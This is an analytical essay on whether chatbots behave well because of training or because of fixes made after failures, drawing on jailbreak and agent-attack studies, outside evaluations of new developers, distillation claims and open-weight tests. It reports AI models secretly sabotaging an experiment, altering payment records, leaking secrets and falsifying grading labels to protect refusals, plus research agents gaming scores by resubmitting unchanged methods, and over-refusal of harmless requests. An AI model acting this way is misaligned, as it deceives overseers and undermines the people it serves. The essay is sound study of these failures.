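The diagnosis partly supports both explanations. A defender of the training explanation can say that the old recipe worked for the kind of use it was built for, and that training on principles later improved behaviour in very different situations. A defender of the patching explanation can reply that Claude's good behaviour ended roughly where its training data did, and was extended only after someone noticed the failure. For ordinary chat, which is what "acceptable" refers to here, the first argument seems to matter more. But people now use chatbots for far more than chat, and each new kind of use may need its own repairs.

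Under the rule for telling patches from recipes, the advice data is a patch for blackmail. But Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5, so they count as part of the recipe when explaining behaviour that nobody was trying to fix. The transfer ratio roughly measures how much a patch contributes to that untargeted behaviour.

None of this makes ratings harder to exploit. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

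### Four failures from summer 2026

In the broader search for failures mentioned earlier, Lynch and colleagues found four kinds.

In the first scenario, a model objects to an experiment on another AI and may secretly disable the experiment. In the second, a founder closing his company asks the model to alter records of a payment to himself. In the third, the model is working in an AI company that is publishing a misleading safety result. There, Opus 4.5 coached a nervous employee to raise the matter with outsiders. The researchers had no reliable way to count such coaching, so they counted how often a model leaked confidential information itself.

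In the fourth failure, a model had to grade whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused for ethical reasons, and according to the prompt, an honest label would help train such refusals away.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sabotage | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Altering records | 40% | 15% | 5% | 65% | 30% |
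| Leaking information | 5% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Giving a false label | 62% | 83% | 74% | 11% | 1% |

The first three rows are based on only 20 runs per model, and the last on 90. The false labels were clearly connected to their consequences. When the prompt said that the other label would be penalised, Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74% to 3%.

Anthropic's broad training evidently did not prevent every related failure. But these figures can't provide a transfer ratio, because Lynch and colleagues tested no Claude model from before the repair. Testing Sonnet 4 on the same scenarios would supply that baseline. The table is also a poor guide to which company's models are safer, because the researchers developed the scenarios by trial and error against particular models and chose grading examples about AI welfare and surveillance, topics on which Claude models tend to raise moral objections.

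The training that taught Claude to reason about ethics may have caused the false labels, but this is only a guess. A model that cares more about doing right might refuse to hide a payment and also falsify a label that it expects to cause harm. Testing this would require two versions of the same model, one of them without the ethical training.

A stricter definition of following instructions reduced Claude Mythos Preview's rate of false labels from 86% to 7%. However, it then gave no valid label in 76% of cases, mostly because it refused. The researchers regard refusing as acceptable, but anyone who needed the labels would still have to get them some other way.

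### Automated researchers and ten repairs

The single-benchmark experiments by Chen and colleagues were a side study. In the main study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery, invented facts and leaks of private information. For each failure, the agents were scored on three to five benchmarks at once and never saw the test questions. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of the benchmarks scored zero. Each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and a search could last 48 hours.

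The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting a flawed measure of success). On a held-out benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The improvement also appeared in nearly all of the open-ended audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. So a repair aimed at a known failure can generalise, and working on several different versions of the failure seems to help a good deal. However, even a method with a transfer ratio of 0.1 could beat the untrained model.

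Chen and colleagues also checked whether methods with better benchmark scores did better in the audits. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method improved the audit score by 6.2 points and the top-ranked method by 6.6. For deception, the mid-ranked method did as well as the top-ranked one. Further gains on the benchmark may have stopped carrying over to the audits, or the small models may have had little room left to improve. Two failures with four methods each are too few to tell which explanation is right.

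How the developer trains on corrections may matter as much as what the corrections are. In the work on flattery, agents that could only train the model to imitate examples of their choice closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another. Agents that could choose any training method closed 68% and 33%. The agents were trying to improve on both benchmarks, so this doesn't test transfer, and each figure comes from a single run. Still, the results suggest that a better training method can make fixes spread further, as in the earlier example of a recipe that makes patches more effective.

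Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Opus 4.8, a commercial model, that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's training, closed 72%.

This result gives the patching explanation some support, since a small set of targeted examples did nearly as well as the company's full process. The support is limited because the early version had already received some alignment training, and the comparison covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. The same kind of audit also guided the search and graded the result. If the full process is more than a collection of patches, it should do better on failures that Sonnet 5 had not worked on, and a comparison on those failures would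 test this.

### GPT-3.5 and the harmless sum

A much older case shows an unusually clear sign of a narrow patch. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected jailbreak texts shared online and combined them with questions on subjects OpenAI's policies prohibited. The table shows how often three versions of GPT-3.5 answered those questions.

| | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
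|---|---|---|---|
| With texts from the main jailbreak communities | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| With texts from smaller communities | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| With no jailbreak text | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |

If the texts from the main communities are the target, the transfer ratio from March to November is 0.88 for the texts from smaller communities and −0.02 for the plain questions. The fix worked well on close variants but had no effect on the plain questions.

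The researchers then took the texts that had stopped working and replaced the forbidden question with a harmless one, such as what 1 plus 1 equals. The November version still refused. A model that had become better at recognising harmful requests would have answered, so it was apparently reacting to the surrounding text. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard, which could have been a separate filter or training that taught the model to reject anything resembling the known texts. As in the fortnightly tests described earlier, freshly generated attacks worked better than known ones.

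The refused sum is better evidence of a narrow fix than the unchanged rate for plain questions. In March, GPT-3.5 already refused nearly all plain questions about fraud and illegal activity, so there was little to improve. It answered most plain questions about political lobbying and legal advice, but OpenAI may not have been trying very hard to stop that.

### Broad training chosen by repeated testing

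One objection is that the broad training was itself a product of repeated testing. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many versions of their datasets was one of the most important parts of their work. They also describe Anthropic's standard process as trying solutions until one does well on a held-out test. A test used this way gradually stops being held out, because the developer keeps whatever happens to score well on it.

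Part of this effect is luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 datasets that all produce a true failure rate of 5%, and tests each with 200 independent runs. The lowest measured rate will be about 2.4% on average. This kind of luck can't explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but it could easily produce a difference between 3% and 1%.

The other part is harder to rule out. A dataset may really improve behaviour in the three blackmail-type scenarios for some reason that doesn't apply elsewhere, and repeated testing would favour it. The wider audit partly guards against this. But Anthropic also runs alignment assessments while it trains its models, so over several releases the audit can influence the training.

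Chen and colleagues were more careful about this in their main study. They used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods and kept the open-ended audit for the final test, so the audit results didn't influence the choice. They also caught 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by luck.

If the objection is right, developers found their general recipe much as they find patches, so the patching explanation is partly right about how the recipe arose. The recipe could still produce good behaviour in situations that nobody had tested, as the training explanation claims. To check, someone outside the company would have to write new test cases after the developer had finished training, and the developer would get only one attempt at them.

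## First releases from new developers

A new company can copy published training methods, but it has had no users of its own to report failures. Its first chatbot is therefore about as close as outsiders can get to a model trained with these methods but not yet patched. If chatbots behave well because their failures get patched, this one should behave clearly worse than an experienced developer's.

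The comparison needs some entry rules:

- The chatbot is the developer's first public assistant. Beta versions and apps available in only one country count as predecessors.
- The release date is known, and testers reach the chatbot within about four weeks, before the company has learned much from its users.
- Testers record the exact version. This is easiest with published weights, which also rule out later repairs.
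- An established developer's model answers the same prompts, and the same grader judges both.

The first rule is harder to apply than it looks, because a developer's first well-known model may not be its first release. DeepSeek became famous outside China in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1, but it had offered chat models since November 2023, so R1 fails the rule. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, also fails, because the company's Kimi app had been public since October 2023. The number of conversations a company has had the chance to learn from matters most, and a company learns less from a little-used predecessor than from a popular one.

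### Ordinary users and attackers

A newcomer's score depends heavily on whether the tester behaves like a user or an attacker. If a share a of all conversations are attacks, the overall failure rate is

F = (1 − a) · F_ordinary + a · F_attack

Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and every time someone attacks it. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the overall failure rate is 0.11%, only about a tenth higher than it would be without attacks.

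R1's results differed widely between two kinds of test. Within two weeks of R1's release, Cisco ran a program that searches for jailbreaks on 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful tasks. It found a jailbreak for all 50. According to SecurityWeek, the same program succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% against the other models.

In February, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested R1 and 11 other models with risky questions. R1 refused about 68% of them, some ten percentage points fewer than the best model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, but the evaluators classed none of its answers as harmful. A model can evidently answer a risky question harmlessly and still give in to every determined attacker.

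Neither test used a random sample of everyday requests, so neither gives a launch failure rate.

### The available cases

The most thorough outside tests of newer developers come from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, including R1-0528, the May 2025 revision of R1. The table lists its results alongside the other tests of DeepSeek and tests of the first releases from two earlier newcomers, France's Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

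| Release | Known training method | Test | Result | Established models, same test | Entry rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, September 2023 | Example answers from public datasets | 175 unsafe prompts, with a safety system prompt (Mistral's own test) | Declined all | No rate given | Met, except for the comparison |
| xAI's Grok, November 2023 | Few details | No misbehaviour rate at launch | | | First release, but no rate |
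| DeepSeek 67B Chat, November 2023 | Example answers, then preference comparisons | Do-Not-Answer, a public set of questions to refuse (DeepSeek's own test) | About 98 out of 100 | ChatGPT about the same, GPT-4 slightly lower | Met, if an earlier coding model doesn't count |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Checkable rewards, example answers and ratings | HarmBench attacks (Cisco) | 100% worked | o1 26%, others 36–96% | Not a first release |
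| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | As above | Risky questions in Chinese | 68% refused, 0% harmful | Qwen1.5-32B-Chat 78% refused | Not a first release |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | Further training of R1 | Malicious requests with a common jailbreak (CAISI) | 94% answered | US models 8% | Not a first release, tested months later |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Checkable rewards and self-grading | Agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points (CAISI) | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English | Not a misbehaviour rate | Not a first release |

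Mistral's model had almost no alignment training beyond example answers and, as the company acknowledged, no moderation mechanisms. Its refusals came from a few general sentences in a system prompt that Mistral had ready at launch. This minimal training and a general instruction seem to have been enough for the model to refuse plainly harmful requests. DeepSeek's first general chatbot did about as well as ChatGPT, which had by then been public for a year. Both results favour the training explanation, but only slightly, because the companies tested their own models and a score of 98 out of 100 is too close to the maximum to distinguish a good model from an excellent one.

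All 50 of Cisco's attacks worked on R1, but 48 (96%) worked on at least one other model, so R1's result is weaker evidence for patching than it first appears. With only 50 prompts, R1's true failure rate could be as low as about 94%. The other models' rates differ from each other far more than R1's differs from the worst of theirs, which suggests that experience alone doesn't make a developer's models hard to attack.

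*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with several generations of models from OpenAI, an experienced developer. It found ten times as many unsafe answers from R1 as from o3-mini. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had also done better than R1 in an earlier study, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, appeared to have done worse, though the researchers had not checked the older models' unsafe answers by hand. R1 therefore seems to fall between OpenAI's first chatbot and its second generation on this test. The patching explanation predicts something like this for a company with a short history, but so does a training recipe that has improved since 2022.

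CAISI's results also bear on whether newcomers catch up. By May 2025, DeepSeek had millions of users, and there had been public reports of how easily R1 could be jailbroken. R1-0528 still answered 94% of malicious requests, and CAISI calls it the most secure of the three models tested, including the later V3.1. DeepSeek apparently did not give jailbreaks much priority, so its record is weak evidence of what a newcomer that worked hard to patch them could have achieved.

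### An experienced developer with similar gaps

CAISI's 2026 assessments include DeepSeek V4, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, none of which is its developer's first release. GLM-5.2 is a useful contrast with first releases because Z.ai has been releasing language models since March 2021, so inexperience is unlikely to explain any failures.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models did. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

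Z.ai has released models for five years, yet it shares some weaknesses with DeepSeek. If inexperience explained DeepSeek's results, Z.ai should have done better in every area. Company priorities or different rules about what to refuse would explain the shared weaknesses more easily. But GLM-5.2 resisted familiar attacks and complied with a less familiar kind of task, which is roughly the pattern years of patching would produce.

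The comparison with US models was also uneven. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its published weights, without whatever filters Z.ai uses in its own service, but tested the US models with their system-level safeguards on. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI had run DeepSeek's weights locally too.

Filters can greatly reduce unsafe answers. DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the rate of unsafe answers with and without the company's "risk control" system. The system lowered the rate from around 15% to 5% for V3, and from above 20% to around 10% for R1. The protected models also rejected about a quarter of requests. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o was in the same group as the unprotected R1, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 were in the same group as the protected R1. A company testing its own model may well choose questions that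 suit it, but the size of the filter's effect doesn't depend on comparisons with other companies' models.

### Fixes that arrive through another company's chatbot

A developer with no users can still benefit from another developer's users through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If the older model's answers reflect years of corrections, the new model can pick those up, along with the benefits of a training recipe that its own developer never ran. A first release may then behave well for reasons that have little to do with the method its developer describes.

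In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest answers, Just Security reports. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory that called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' work, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Two days later, Anthropic attributed a further 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

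China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson arguing that distillation is common practice worldwide and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP (*China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). The accusers have an obvious commercial or national interest, and their figures count exchanges rather than measure how much any model's behaviour changed.

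Even if the accusations are entirely true, they explain little about first releases. The advisory dates the activity from "at least late 2024", about a year after DeepSeek and Moonshot launched their first chatbots. The activity could have affected R1 and later models.

For those later models, the number of exchanges is large enough to matter. Even DeepSeek, which had the smallest share of the 16 million, had about 150,000, while the repair of an early Opus 4.8 took only about 2,400 training examples. Some of DeepSeek's alleged requests concerned alignment, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* notes that such grades could be used to train a reward model. A new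 model trained with that reward model would inherit Claude's judgment of answers as well as its answers.

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. White House official Michael Kratsios said in April that distillation can strip out guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This seems plausible for refusals, because a company paying for useful answers has little reason to collect refusals. But politeness, clear explanations and admissions of uncertainty come with the useful answers. So distillation probably boosts the apparent good behavior of a new developer's model more in ordinary conversation than under attack. Ordinary conversation is also the behavior that matters for deciding whether training or patching explains why chatbots behave well.

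According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar. If so, anyone testing those services at the time may have been testing Claude instead. Testers can avoid this problem by running published weights on their own machines, as CAISI does.

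### Which way the other differences push

Distillation is one of several differences between a newcomer and an established developer. Some of these differences make the newcomer's training method look better than it is, and others make the newcomer's inexperience look more important than it is.

| Difference | Effect on the newcomer's results | Explanation it wrongly favours |
|---|---|---|
| Training on other chatbots' answers | Better | Training |
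| Public safety data and published tests | Better | Training |
| Staff hired from established developers | Better | Training |
| Less money spent on safety training | Worse | Patching |
| Looser rules about what to refuse | Worse | Patching |
| Weaker pretrained model | Usually worse | Patching |
| Bare weights compared with a filtered service | Worse | Patching |

What staff learned in earlier jobs is the hardest influence to allow for, because nobody can separate out its effect. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and Anthropic's came from OpenAI, so both companies started with some knowledge of what goes wrong. Public data is easier to trace. Many of the instruction datasets available in 2023 contained ChatGPT's answers, so a company that trained on them could inherit OpenAI's fixes without ever using its service.

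Low safety spending seems to account for a good part of R1's weakness. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) gave models in the R1 series additional safety training, and they then consistently refused harmful requests that the originals had answered. By the rule used here, this training was a patch, since the researchers were responding to R1's known failures. It would have been part of the recipe if DeepSeek had included it before launch, as other companies do with safety examples by default. A new developer's model that lacks standard safety training is therefore a poor test of the standard recipe.

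An example in *RealSafe-R1* also shows why refusal rules matter. When asked about ways of executing a person, a 32-billion-parameter R1 model began listing historical and current methods. *RealSafe-R1* counts this answer as unsafe and the retrained model's refusal as an improvement, although an encyclopedia has an article on the same subject. xAI advertised the first Grok as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots declined, so a test that counts answers as failures would partly have measured how permissive xAI meant Grok to be. The fairest tests use only requests that every company in the comparison says its model should refuse, and faults such as deception that no policy allows.

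One way to account for weaker pretrained models is to compare models of similar ability instead of similar age. CAISI estimates that the best US models tend to be about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Taken literally, that would match R1 with an American model from May 2024, such as the GPT-4o version that did about as badly as R1 in DeepSeek's own test. But R1 was far better at mathematics than GPT-4o, so matching models by a single estimate of the gap can be misleading. A weaker model may also give less useful help to a criminal, so the table shows only the usual direction.

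### Looking for traces of another chatbot

The simplest check for inheritance is to ask a new model who made it, many times, in several languages and without a system prompt. Shortly after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. A year earlier, Grok had declined a request because it went against OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had accidentally picked some up.

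According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text when it pretrained V3, but found that some web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. A chatbot that gives another chatbot's name as its own is therefore good evidence that the other chatbot's text got into the training data, but weak evidence that anyone meant to copy it. The absence of this mistake is even weaker evidence that the training data contains no such text, because a developer can delete every mention of ChatGPT and keep the answers.

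Shared oddities are better evidence of inherited fixes than shared good behaviour is, because two well-trained models often give the same sensible answer independently. If a new developer's first model refused to add 1 and 1 when the question appeared inside a known jailbreak text, as GPT-3.5 did, it would probably have inherited that fix by training on either OpenAI's outputs or the same public jailbreaks.

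A tester can also do this systematically by taking two possible sources, chatbots A and B, and collecting harmless but borderline requests that one answers and the other refuses. The tester then counts how often the new chatbot's response matches A's. In an invented example with 200 such requests, it matches 130 times, or 65%. If the new chatbot were equally likely to match either one, a result this lopsided would occur well under once in a thousand tries.

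But A's choices may just be more typical of chatbots in general. The tester should therefore give the same requests to models that came out before A existed, since they cannot have learned from it. If those models side with A 60% of the time, the newcomer's extra five points could easily be chance, and little evidence remains that it inherited its choices from A.

Anthropic's countermeasures may provide a rough experiment on later releases. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports Anthropic's October 2026 claim that its new safeguards leave distillers with 90% to 99% less data. If copied answers had contributed much to the accused companies' chatbots, the next generation should improve more slowly in ordinary conversation. But the companies could switch to another source, in which case a slowdown might never appear.

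### What good and bad first releases would show

A well-behaved first chatbot from a new developer supports the training explanation, but the more fixes it inherited from older chatbots, the weaker this evidence is. In the earlier example, good behaviour had a probability of 60% under the training explanation and 20% under the patching explanation. If the developer had trained its chatbot on a mature chatbot's answers, the 20% might rise to 50%, and the likelihood ratio would drop from 3 to 1.2.

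A bad first release is ambiguous because the company may have skipped most safety training. If it did a normal amount, then on the same figures, bad behaviour has a probability of 40% under the training explanation and 80% under the patching one, so a bad release favours patching by two to one. If it skipped most safety training, bad behaviour would be likely under either explanation. With probabilities of 75% and 90%, the ratio is again only 1.2.

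Results that go against the known biases are the most informative. It would be strong evidence for training if a newcomer did little safety work, showed no trace of another chatbot and still behaved well with ordinary users. A newcomer that often misbehaved despite using the full published recipe and many answers borrowed from other chatbots would be strong evidence for patching. No case in the table is close to either of these. Mistral's and DeepSeek's first chatbots are slight evidence for training, and R1 mostly shows what happens when a developer puts little effort into resisting attacks.

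Someone could still improve on this with little effort. Mistral and DeepSeek published the weights of their first chatbots, so a tester can run them today on the opening messages of WildChat conversations from autumn 2023. WildChat also includes the answers OpenAI's models gave at the time, and it came out in 2024, too late for either company's first chatbot to have trained on it. One grader could then judge both sets of answers without knowing which models wrote them. This would compare two companies' first attempts with a service that had already had about a year of fixes.

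## Open-weight models that cannot be patched after release

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall or fix the copies other people have downloaded. Any fault that nobody noticed before release stays in every unmodified copy. If chatbots behave well because their failures get patched, such a model should misbehave noticeably in ordinary use, and a live service should become better behaved than it as the developer fixes the faults people find.

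Only the weights of an open-weight model stay fixed after release. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes technical safeguards as layers, starting with training, followed by filters and similar controls in the product, and then monitoring once people are using it. Published weights contain only the first layer. A company that hosts the model can add its own filter and system prompt and change them at any time, so a fault can disappear from the hosted model while remaining in the weights.

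Anyone can also retrain a copy. According to Bengio and colleagues, people have altered many open models to disable their safeguards, and fewer than 100 training examples can undo attempts to make a model forget harmful knowledge. Retraining for innocent purposes can change behaviour too. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* compared 14 medical models with the general models they came from. Only seven had become safer, and the average change was about three percentage points. The results of testing a popular variant therefore partly reflect changes made by whoever retrained it.

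The developer of an open-weight model can still put fixes into its next version. It may also learn from closed models, since open and closed developers regularly adopt each other's safety techniques. So a model that behaves well without patches after release may still depend on fixes first made for earlier versions or for closed models.

### Running the frozen-weights test

1. Download the developer's original files and record their hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.
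2. Run the model on your own machine without a filter, once with no system prompt and once with the developer's recommended prompt, if there is one.
3. Record everything else that can affect the answers. This includes the software version, the way it formats a conversation, the limit on answer length, any tools, whether the model reasons before answering, and whether the copy uses rounded weights to save memory. It also includes the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words.
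4. Give the model a random sample of recent everyday requests.
5. Some months later, repeat the test with the old requests and a new random sample. Have one grader judge all the answers together in random order.

If the failure rate on the old requests changes by more than chance would explain, something in the software or settings has changed, because the model hasn't. The new requests show whether people have started asking for things the model handles worse. Giving the same requests to a live service each time shows whether its developer's fixes have kept up.

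This design also avoids much of the age-period-cohort problem. In the earlier notation, γ is the trend in release quality, α is the effect of a release's age and π is the effect of the calendar date. Nobody patches frozen weights, so α is zero as long as testers avoid prompts that people found by probing that particular model. Following one model over time then gives π, and testing many models at once gives γ.

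### gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2

OpenAI provides the closest match between frozen weights and a live service, because it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 while continuing to run ChatGPT. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model whose weights are not public, by testing both as agents that carry out tasks with simulated email, files and other software.

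In a direct attack, the user tries to make the agent do harm. In an indirect attack, the user's request is harmless, but someone else has planted instructions where the agent will find them. An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully achieved the harmful goal. The researchers also measured how many harmless tasks each agent could complete. The table gives results overall and for four of the 14 areas of work. Each cell lists gpt-oss-120b first and GPT-5.2 second.

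| Area | Harmless tasks completed | Direct attacks that worked | Indirect attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 areas | 36.2%, 80.5% | 46.5%, 58.8% | 28.5%, 46.7% |
| Office workflow | 56.8%, 76.4% | 61.7%, 69.1% | 7.2%, 63.1% |
| File systems | 61.7%, 80.0% | 70.0%, 83.6% | 32.8%, 44.3% |
| Windows | 67.9%, 74.6% | 33.3%, 44.6% | 14.7%, 13.0% |
| Telecommunications | 65.0%, 71.8% | 56.0%, 60.7% | 53.1%, 43.3% |

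Overall, the frozen model, gpt-oss-120b, did less harm, but mostly because it was less capable. Chen, Liu and colleagues say it went along with most attacks but often failed to finish them. The Windows and telecommunications tasks allow a fairer comparison, because the two models scored within seven points of each other on harmless tasks in those areas. There, gpt-oss-120b did somewhat better against direct attacks and the same or worse against indirect ones.

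If later fixes had made a large difference to this sort of behaviour, GPT-5.2 should have been clearly ahead. That is only weak evidence against patching, because the models differ in several other ways:

- GPT-5.2 is newer, so it probably had a better recipe and more inherited fixes, which should have helped it.
- OpenAI can filter requests to a model it hosts, which should also have helped GPT-5.2.
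- The researchers had developed the attacks against GPT-5.1, a close relative of GPT-5.2, which probably hurt it.
- OpenAI may have made few fixes to GPT-5.2 before the test, in which case there was little patching to detect.

The software around a model can matter more than any of these. When Chen, Liu and colleagues moved GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's agent software to another program, OpenClaw, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 58.8% to 38.6%. That 20-point drop is larger than the 12-point overall gap between GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b. A tester who ran the two models in different programs could therefore have ranked either one as safer, depending on which program each model ran in.

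OpenClaw also allows a comparison between an open and a closed model of similar ability. The open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 83.3% of the harmless tasks, slightly more than GPT-5.2's 78.5%. Direct attacks worked on it 59.6% of the time, 21 percentage points more often than on GPT-5.2. But the two models come from different companies, and DeepSeek's earlier models had also been easy to attack, apparently because the company made preventing attacks a low priority.

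Almost all the agents refused nearly every time when the researchers stated the harmful goals plainly, without an optimised attack, so these rates don't describe everyday behaviour.

### Seventy-two models in a simulated hospital

The health-attendant study, published in April 2026, gave 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot and issued 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. A judge model counted an answer as a violation if it broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones.

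The 49-point gap is weaker evidence for patching than it seems. Developers could have fixed only the proprietary models after release, but the researchers reached those models through APIs, where a customer can often request a particular dated version. One they tested, the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, broke the rules 93.3% of the time, about as often as the worst open models. It had been available for about two years, and OpenAI had evidently not fixed this weakness.

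This same version had resisted well-known jailbreaks much better than its predecessor in the fortnightly tests described earlier. OpenAI's changes did not make the model generally reluctant to do harm. The study didn't include the predecessor, so it can't be used to calculate a transfer ratio.

Among the open models, size and release date explain much of the variation. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 45 of them, which amounts to

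violation rate ≈ 69.2% − 10.5 · s − 13.0 · d

where s says how much larger than average the model is, on a logarithmic scale, and d how much newer. Both are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the 45 models typically differ. An open model one standard deviation above average in both would have a predicted violation rate of 45.7%. That closes roughly half of the gap to the proprietary models. The companies don't publish the sizes of the proprietary models, so the same calculation can't include them.

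After controlling for size and release date, the researchers found no difference between the four families of open models, though four is too few to be sure. As with the simpler correlation reported earlier, the effect of release date can't come from fixes made after release, but it could come from fixes carried over from earlier models, better training recipes or better pretraining.

The researchers also tried a simple patch on the 17 models that had broken the rules more than 80% of the time. They added a general reminder to behave responsibly in the system prompt and after each instruction. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One small medical model began refusing 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, but still broke the rules on most harmful ones. Mistral had reported much better results from a safety prompt on its first chatbot, but its test used plainly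 unsafe chat requests. A harmful order to a robot can look like routine hospital work, and a reminder doesn't help if the model doesn't recognize the harm.

### Successive Llama and GPT models

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published kinds of jailbreak on four of Meta's open-weight Llama models and eight GPT models. The attacks generally worked less often on newer models, most clearly within each family.

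The trend across Llama versions fits both explanations. Meta couldn't fix a version it had already released, but it could train the next one against attacks that had worked. The trend for the GPT models is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI could also have changed the service around them.

The dates of the attacks could help separate the two explanations for Llama. Meta may have trained a new version against attacks published before its release, but not against those published afterwards. A tester could treat the earlier attacks as the target and the later ones as held-out cases, then calculate the transfer ratio from the old version to the new one. A low ratio would suggest that Meta had mostly trained against known attacks. This works only because the weights are frozen, since the developer of a live service could have fixed the later attacks as well.

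The researchers prepared the attacks using Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, so the attacks may work best against older models, which could explain some of the trend. Model size also complicates the comparison. Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes resisted only because they couldn't follow a complicated attack.

The grading was stricter than in most such studies. An attack counted as successful only if the answer fully delivered what the harmful question asked for. On 330 answers that people had labelled, the automatic grader was right 95% of the time. The grading method from the fortnightly tests was right only 29% of the time on them, because it counted almost any cooperative reply as a success. That method does better in normal use, since the 330 answers exclude refusals, which are easy to grade. The attack rates in the fortnightly tests are still probably too high, although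 a consistently lenient grader would not by itself produce a sudden drop.

The trend is less clear in a test without jailbreaks. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 3,000 requests for dangerous scientific help. Llama 3.3 gave answers that broke the rules 54.5% of the time. Of the two Llama 4 models, the larger, Maverick, did better at 34.8%, but the smaller, Scout, did slightly worse at 58.1%.

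### Effort, policy and missing filters

The same test shows that open models are not always worse than closed ones.

| Model | Weights public when tested | Answers that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | No | 20.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 43.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 50.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 80.3% |
| Grok 3 | No | 84.0% |
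| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 84.9% |

xAI could have patched Grok 3 at any time, but it did about as badly as R1. xAI had advertised its first chatbot as more permissive than others, so policy is a likely reason. Maverick, which Meta could not patch, did better than GPT-4.1.

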